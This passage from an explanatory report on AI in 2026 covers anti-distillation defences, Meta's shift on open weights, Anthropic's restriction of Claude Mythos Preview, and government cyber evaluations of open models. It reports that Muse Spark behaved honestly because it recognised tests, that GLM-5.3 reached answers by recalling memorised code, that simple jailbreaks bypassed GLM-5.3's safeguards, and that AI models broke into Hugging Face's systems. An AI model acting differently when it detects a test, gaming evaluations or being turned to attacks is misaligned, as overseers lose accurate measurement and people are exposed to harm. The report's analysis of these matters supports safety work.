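Anthropic's protections also cause problems for honest customers. Many programs shorten or rewrite the earlier parts of a long conversation to save space, and some of them now get an error message. Their developers can change the software or leave out the affected traces, but Claude then works without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a company that sends a million legitimate requests a day could have up to 1,000 of them blocked. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*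 noted that legitimate users may have to pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake.

Some researchers already distrusted Anthropic's restrictions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it altered how the model handled questions about AI research and did not tell users. It soon switched to a classifier like those it uses for other dangerous subjects. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the quick correction but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

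The 90% to 99% figure has not been independently checked. It covers only reasoning tokens taken from Anthropic's own platform, not ordinary answers or anything distillers get from other companies. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to detect, so an undetected campaign would look like a success for the defences. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system.

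When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share it with Anthropic. The limits on reasoning traces still apply, but CNAS warns that when customers go through a cloud company, developers may see little of the other evidence that links one suspicious account to another.

Even a 99% reduction might leave enough to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by that much, about 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. After a 90% reduction, about 15 million would remain, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. Anthropic counts reasoning tokens, not exchanges, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a developer that chooses its questions well might not need the rest.

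Moonshot released the weights of its powerful Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before the defences took full effect, so the release doesn't show that they failed. Models that Chinese developers train entirely after October 2026 will be a better test. If distillation matters as much as CNAS believes, those models should fall further behind in coding and tool use, unless their developers find another model to distil.

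## Meta keeps its best model closed, 2026

From 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published the weights of its Llama models, so developers could build on an American model without buying access under a false name. DeepSeek openly used some of them to make smaller versions of R1. In April 2026, Meta launched a much better model, Muse Spark, and kept its weights private. It released the weights of a version of Muse Spark in October, three days after announcing newer models that it kept closed. Meta had begun as a supplier of open models and then moved most of the way towards the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic.

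### From Llama to Muse Spark

In March 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Llama had been downloaded a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Llama's early licence did not let people use it to build competing services. City AM's *Meta’s Llama* argued that Meta gained a lot from releasing the weights, because outside programmers improved the models at their own expense and the company's openness attracted engineers. Giving Llama away also cost Meta little, since Meta made its money from advertising. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, according to Nolan's (2025) *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*.

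Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a larger one, Behemoth, which it planned to use to help train other models. Users reported uneven quality and bugs, and Meta blamed software problems during the launch. Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work. Meta made a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI, and City AM reported that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

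At the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about AI that would surpass human abilities. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier, he had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop giving its AI away if doing so became irresponsible.

A new team under Alexandr Wang built Muse Spark in nine months. It scored 52 on a broad index of AI ability, while the two Llama 4 models scored 18 and 13, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. People could use it in Meta's app and on its website but could not download it. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model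 under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported the same day that Meta planned to release a version under an open-source licence.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Public |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Private |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Public |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Private |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Public, with commercial limits |

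Meta distilled Muse into Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model designed to run on a laptop, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Meta made Muse Spark Open by giving more safety training to Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model it had launched in August, as Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Users of open weights got this version about two months after Meta's paying customers got the closed one.

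### Safety and commercial reasons

Wang told Bloomberg that Meta had kept Muse Spark closed because tests early in training showed higher risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. Meta was less worried about cyberattacks and loss of control, saying the model could not act independently enough to carry out the scenarios it had considered. The Decoder noted that Muse Spark often recognised that a scenario was a test and gave this as a reason to behave honestly. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

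The published evidence does not make clear why a model line that was too risky to release in April was safe enough in October. The extra safety training can't be the whole explanation, because anyone with the weights can undo a model's refusals. Meta's later tests may have shown that the biological risk was lower than it had feared. The marginal risk may also have fallen, because Moonshot and Z.ai had released strong open-weight models in the meantime. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework and promises a full evaluation report soon. It does not describe any attempt to fine-tune the model into a dangerous version, a test OpenAI had run on gpt-oss.

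The Decoder suggested a commercial reason, that Meta's enormous spending on AI now had to pay for itself. In 2024, Zuckerberg had argued that releasing weights didn't undercut Meta's revenue because the company didn't sell access to its models. That argument no longer applied once Meta began selling API access to its models and launched Muse Code, a programming tool that competes with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If Meta had published the weights of its newest model, hosting companies could have offered the same model and charged less.

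Muse Spark Open's licence deals with this problem. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its gross revenue passed $20 million in the last 12 months. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* read this as a way to attract developers while stopping cloud companies from profiting freely from Meta's research. The rule doesn't prevent misuse, so it is good evidence that Meta cared about revenue. The licence also forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses, but Meta can't monitor private copies.

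Meta's shares rose 6% on the day Muse Spark launched. The rise is weak evidence about the decision to keep the model closed, because investors may simply have been relieved that Meta had a good model again.

Meta appears to have settled on releasing strong models but not its strongest, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. In October, Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. But Zuckerberg has suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret, which is hard to reconcile with Meta keeping Muse Wonder closed.

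### How Muse Spark Open compares with other open models

Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token. Meta ran it on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the two machines' combined terabyte. The computers read only about 42 gigabytes of weights for each token, so they can produce text at a usable speed. They are expensive, but an office could buy them without building a data centre.

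Meta's own results put Muse Spark Open far ahead of other American open-weight models. On JobBench, which tests how well a model carries out work tasks, it scored 61.8, compared with 31.1 for Thinking Machines' Inkling and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 were better at command-line programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open 76.4.

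Muse Spark Open did best on MCP-Atlas, where it scored 89.2, higher than every rival Meta listed, including the Chinese ones. The test gives a model a task in plain language, and the model has to work out which of 220 software tools to use and then use them in the right order. Meta chose which test results to publish, however, so this score doesn't mean that the models are equal overall.

Nathan Lambert makes a less flattering comparison in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam (the first model from the American start-up Reflection AI), he counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one. He thinks the two new models roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese models. He used to consider American open models largely irrelevant to users who needed top performance, but now considers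 them "behind but relevant".

Lambert also pointed out that Meta was competing with Chinese models that were two or three months old, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro followed within weeks of Muse Spark Open. The French company Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4, with about a trillion weights, but had not released the weights when Lambert wrote on 17 October.

There are also more Chinese suppliers. Besides Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the phone maker Xiaomi and Ant, the company behind the payment service Alipay, publish weights. Ant released Ling 3.1 Flash, with 560 billion weights, the day before Muse Spark Open came out. If one of these companies stopped releasing its models, users would have several others to choose from, more than American users had when Meta stopped.

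These companies can make money from models they give away. According to Interconnects, Z.ai reportedly reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, largely by installing models on customers' own machines. Richard Bian, who runs product operations for Ant's models, sees releasing open weights as a product strategy that lets a company draw on developers around the world. In ChinaTalk's *Why a Chinese AI Lab’s Product Lead Thinks AGI is “Inevitable”*, he argues that making a profit on each sale is harder than paying for the equipment.

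### When users moved to Chinese models

It is hard to measure which country's open models people use. A download count, like Zuckerberg's billion, rises whenever a machine fetches the files. A company whose servers fetch a model every time they restart can add thousands of downloads, while one that downloads it once and serves a million customers adds one. Small models also have an advantage in download counts because more people can run them.

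Another measure is the number of derivative models, the fine-tuned versions that people publish. It shows which models developers like to build on, but it misses versions that companies keep private and counts a hobbyist's experiment the same as a bank's product. Derivatives can also be hard to credit to one country. DeepSeek, for example, made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training an American model on the outputs of a Chinese one.

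Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, reflects actual use more closely because it is measured in tokens processed. But it leaves out everyone who runs a model privately or buys access directly from a developer. A programmer who leaves a coding tool running all day may also use more tokens than thousands of people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question.

According to the headline of @IT's 2026 report on RedMonk's analysis, Chinese models made up more than 60% of the AI models that companies use, up from a minority a year and a half earlier. The headline did not specify what the percentage was a share of, so it is better evidence that the Chinese share rose than of how large it is. The rise would have started around the beginning of 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, more than a year before Meta closed Muse Spark.

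Other evidence suggests that Meta's decision came too late to have started the shift. By September 2025, CAISI had reported a surge in downloads of DeepSeek's models. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the most capable open-weight models in summer 2025, it chose models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and none from Meta. The Chinese developers had also been publishing weights for years. The university group behind Z.ai's models released GLM-130B in August 2022, before Meta released the first Llama.

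Meta's weak models probably mattered more than its change of policy. Muse Spark was Meta's first new AI model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*. Anyone with Llama 4 could keep running it, but Meta had nothing better to publish, so people who wanted a better model had to look elsewhere. Keeping Muse Spark closed then delayed a strong American release by about six months. Even if Meta had released the weights in April, many programmers would probably have stayed with Chinese models, because the first Muse Spark was relatively weak at coding and long tasks.

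### What the change means for users

Users who moved from Llama to a Chinese model often got a more generous licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets companies of any size host and sell its models. Products built on Muse Spark Open have to display its name, and large hosts, those above a $20 million limit, need Meta's agreement. But Moonshot sets similar conditions for Kimi K3.1 Pro, including the same limit, so users can't judge a licence by the developer's country. Meta allows people to distil Muse Spark Open into smaller models, which gives developers a legal alternative to taking Claude's answers through fake accounts.

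Developers differ in how much they publish about safety. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes Meta's tests and its decision to launch the closed model, but Meta released Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation was ready. DeepSeek published results showing how easily jailbreaks worked on R1, and Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before wider release. A business therefore can't assume that an American model comes with better safety evidence than a Chinese one.

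The EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, as TechCentral.ie explained. Muse Spark Open may not qualify, because its licence restricts commercial use. Meta has refused to sign the EU's code for AI developers.

Users can run Chinese open-weight models without sending data to China. Lambert usually runs open-weight models through American hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten, so his requests go to those companies rather than to the models' developers. The larger political risk is that the US government might restrict Chinese models and force businesses to replace them.

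Zuckerberg opposed such restrictions in a 6,500-word essay published with Muse Glimmer (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He argued that stricter rules on training data put American developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and that the government should loosen those rules instead (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). Looser rules would also help Meta train its closed models. Wang wants the centre of open AI development to remain in the United States, but he expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that.

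## Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026, a day before Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It was Anthropic's best model for programming, and its skill with code also made it very good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Less than five months later, anyone could download an open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview on a hard test of hacking skill.

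### Why Anthropic held the model back

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that does so. For example, a browser might miscount the items in a list and let a web page read a little of the memory beyond the list's end. This mistake alone might only crash the browser. To take over the computer, an attacker has to find where useful data sits in memory, gain the ability to change it, and then make the browser run the attacker's instructions.

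Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 had found several in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Anthropic. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mozilla had already fixed these vulnerabilities in the next version of Firefox.

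Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting its release. They were most concerned that the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

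Outside testers also found a large improvement. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes significant progress on multi-step simulated attacks, and Epoch AI found a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model from April, became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI released it to the public with safeguards.

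### Who got access

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Beyond the free usage, participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

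Starting with such large companies made sense because when Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw in its software, everyone who installs the update benefits. A hospital that runs its own unusual software benefits much less.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

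The 10,000 figure counts all the flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed. To fix each one, someone has to confirm that the report is correct, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Anthropic said this work had become the main bottleneck, so it planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws towards fixing them. A head start of a few months helps only if the repairs reach users in that time.

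### How far behind open models were in July

In July, UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models in hacking skills. The estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A senior UK AISI official had suggested five to seven months in June, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

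The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest need someone with at least ten years' experience. UK AISI gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. This was true at all four difficulty levels, though the top level had only eight tasks.

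The upper figure comes from simulated company networks called cyber ranges. UK AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going.

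The simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. All the models would probably do worse against a well-defended company. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It considered the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had only a few networks.

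Open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4 Pro got less far on average.

In the US, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly found that the model's hacking skills resembled those of Opus 4.6, which puts the lag at about four months. But Opus 4.6 is older than Mythos Preview, and the assessment's scores show how far GLM-5.2 still trailed the newer model.

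| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, building exploits | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive, hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on hacking puzzles. UK AISI warned that it could not use its four-to-seven-month estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the jump these two models had made in April.

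### Kimi K3 and full code execution

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published preliminary results on 23 July, during a political argument over it.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code and causing a crash to reading and changing memory. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker make the program run any instructions.

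Real attackers also see patches. When a software company publishes one, an attacker can compare the old and new code, find the flaw, and attack people who haven't installed the patch. ExploitBench therefore measures a skill that attackers could use even after Glasswing's partners had fixed a flaw.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The benchmark gives partial credit, so these scores understate the difference. Kimi K3 often got partway through an exploit but did not achieve full code execution on any of the vulnerabilities, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

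K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. A success rate of one in ten is more useful to a criminal who can choose among thousands of such networks than to one who needs to break into a particular company's network.

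The K3 results are less certain than those for GLM-5.2. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the agencies could run, and the agencies based their estimate of K3's overall hacking skill on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview

The gap in finishing exploits soon shrank. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights about two weeks later. CAISI assessed it on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

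Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside Anthropic's control. Kumari reported that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's percentages count only finished exploits, while CAISI's scores include partial credit, so the two can't be compared directly.

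Anthropic wanted tighter rules for models like GLM-5.3, which gave it a reason to emphasise the danger. But Anthropic also sells Claude as the better product, and its result makes a free competitor look nearly as good as Mythos Preview at this task. CAISI's finding supports the broad conclusion, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release.

However, ExploitBench covers only one piece of software. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular had seen closed models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. The lag may therefore be longer for long attacks than for building a single exploit.

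Irregular also found a problem with tests of hacking skill. It had added flaws to public code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts it examined, the model had used code memorized in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original code can find an added flaw by looking for what has changed, but this doesn't work on flaws that were there from the beginning. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so such tests can exaggerate the skill of both open and closed models.

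Memorization can't explain all of GLM-5.3's results. Working with Anthropic's researchers, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash started from public information about two flaws, one recently disclosed in Chrome, and built a working exploit in eight hours, which took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40. People may therefore have less time than before to install updates that fix known flaws.

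A newer government evaluation, published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The table brings together the main estimates. The last lag runs from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Open-weight model | What it roughly matched | Lag | Source |
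|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 on short tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 on a simulated network | Almost 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber tests | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Leading American systems | About 4 months | CAISI, in The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | Under 5 months | Anthropic, in Kumari |

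The first Glasswing partners therefore had about 20 weeks before a model with a comparable ability to build exploits became freely available, and those who joined in June had about 12. Anthropic had expected many companies to reach this level between December 2026 and June 2027, but one reached it earlier, at least in building exploits.

There is no sign that keeping Mythos Preview from the public made open models take longer than usual to catch up. They had been matching generally available closed models in four to seven months, and GLM-5.3 took about as long to match a restricted one. If Z.ai had needed to train on Mythos Preview's answers, the restriction should have slowed it down more. But Anthropic alleges that Z.ai collected answers about hacking from other Claude models, so some of the skill may have reached GLM-5.3 indirectly. GLM-5.3 might also have arrived sooner if Anthropic had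 sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### Could small open models already find the same flaws?

Some critics doubted that Mythos Preview gave its users much of an advantage. AISLE, a company that runs an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, showed small open-weight models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. All eight models detected Mythos Preview's best-known find, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them used only 3.6 billion weights for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens, according to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Another open model worked out the main parts of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

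This was a much easier task than the one Mythos Preview had done, because AISLE had already isolated the flawed code. Most of the work in searching a large program is deciding where to look and rejecting false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), and one of them has a serious flaw. A model that recognises the flaw but also wrongly flags 5% of the other functions gives its user about 500 false alarms to check. The same model would get a perfect score on a test that showed it only the flawed function.

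AISLE answered part of this objection with nano-analyzer, a tool that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw, even with the smallest model. AISLE already knew about that flaw, so better evidence comes from the new bugs the tool found, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that the software around a model matters more than the model, but it released the tool for others to test.

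AISLE's results suggest that defenders without access to Mythos Preview could have found many flaws with cheap open models and good software. Attackers could have done the same, so Anthropic's restriction protected less than it might seem. However, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model that could build complete exploits. A small model that can detect the FreeBSD flaw can't necessarily do this, and even the much larger Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploits on ExploitBench in July.

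### Testing before release

UK AISI and CAISI date closed models from their release, so their estimates leave out any time a finished model spent in private testing. As Lambert argues, leaving out that time makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

Defenders benefit from a developer's lead over open models only once they have access to the developer's model. Suppose a developer finishes a model in February, gives it to security teams in April, and an equally capable open model appears in August. The developer was six months ahead, but the security teams had only four months to use the model before the open one appeared. Private testing shortens this period unless defenders take part in the testing.

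Z.ai waited a little longer than usual to release the weights of GLM-5.3. Its training had greatly improved the model's hacking skill, and the company warned that the model could help attackers as well as defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime, the security partners and subscribers to Z.ai's programming service could use the model on the company's servers.

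*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough to find some serious flaws, but probably not enough to fix them and get the updates to users. Lambert thought Z.ai had taken some of the right precautions, but that they barely mattered once the weights were due for release. He expected another developer to release a similar model if Z.ai withheld the weights. He wants governments or industry groups to help everyone prepare.

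### Safeguards that miss attackers and block defenders

The open models' safeguards did little to stop the testers. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from building exploits or attacking the simulated network, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks.

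GLM-5.2's results are easier to understand given how clearly each request shows its purpose. "Write a program to steal passwords from a hospital" is openly criminal, but "Here is a vulnerable program and its patch, so build an exploit" could come from a criminal or from a security team assessing how serious a flaw is. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks didn't work on Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards in place.

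UK AISI and CAISI measured the American models' hacking skills with the filters turned off, but the public gets versions with the filters on. Anthropic says that Fable 5, which it released to the public in June, passes hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. For someone without special access, the open-weight GLM-5.3 may therefore be more useful for hacking than a closed model that is better at it.

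Defenders can run into the same filters. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which included real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

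Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, so it didn't have to send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to another company. With AI help, the team reconstructed the attack, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours, which it said would usually take days. Hugging Face advised other organisations to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

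Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an interest in drawing this lesson. But it also said that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it was giving the providers feedback. The blocked requests show that filters can hinder a legitimate defender during an incident, but one case can't show how often this happens or how many attacks the same filters prevent.

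### Wider access for vetted defenders

A developer often can't tell from a request whether the customer is attacking or defending, so it can make fewer mistakes of this kind by checking who the customer is. In June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations. It also plans to enlarge its Cyber Verification Program, which would let many more organisations use capabilities like those of Mythos Preview for particular defensive tasks. For everyone else, it released Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest repairs.

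Anthropic admits that this is far from enough. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In June it said that it wanted to offer Mythos-level hacking skills to the general public eventually, but that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed strong enough safeguards.

OpenAI also restricted access to some of its models. In December 2025 it was preparing a trusted access programme for defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. It was also privately testing Aardvark, an AI security researcher that looks for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. By August 2026 organisations had to register to use OpenAI's most capable hacking models.

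Vetting works best for organisations that apply before they need help. A small company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to prove who it is, and a volunteer who maintains important free software may not have a security department to apply on their behalf. Vetted access also doesn't solve the other problem Hugging Face described, because a customer of a closed model still has to send its attack logs, including any stolen passwords in them, to someone else's servers.

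## Anthropic and OpenAI cut off customers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic decided who could start using Mythos Preview, but developers can also cut off existing customers. Anthropic cut off Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 and every user of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, a popular programming tool. Each decision gave customers a reason to consider open models, because no developer can switch off weights that a customer has downloaded. There is much less evidence that many customers switched.

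### Anthropic bars companies controlled from China

Anthropic already refused to serve China and some other countries, but Chinese companies got round this through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

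For example, if a Beijing company owns 60% of a games studio in Singapore, the studio can't use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. A studio with a 30% Chinese shareholder is below the ownership threshold. But the rule covers control in general, so Anthropic could still refuse service if the studio's ownership structure gave that shareholder control.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help intelligence agencies, whatever their staff prefer. It also worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products for the military, or distil it to improve their own models.

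The rule could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. The ownership test was new, and Daily Tribune (2025) quoted the claim that no major American AI company had previously imposed "a formal, public prohibition of this kind". Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), which relayed the revenue estimate, called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That is too broad, because DeepSeek's researchers had already found it hard to use o1's API from mainland China.

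The rule did not keep determined users out. Less than six months later, Anthropic reported large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts. The rule probably had more effect on ordinary subsidiaries unwilling to use false names. It can't explain the rise of Chinese open-weight models, since DeepSeek released R1 eight months before the rule.

### The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5

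In June 2026 Anthropic lost control over who could use its newest models. It had released Fable 5 to the public and given a few Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

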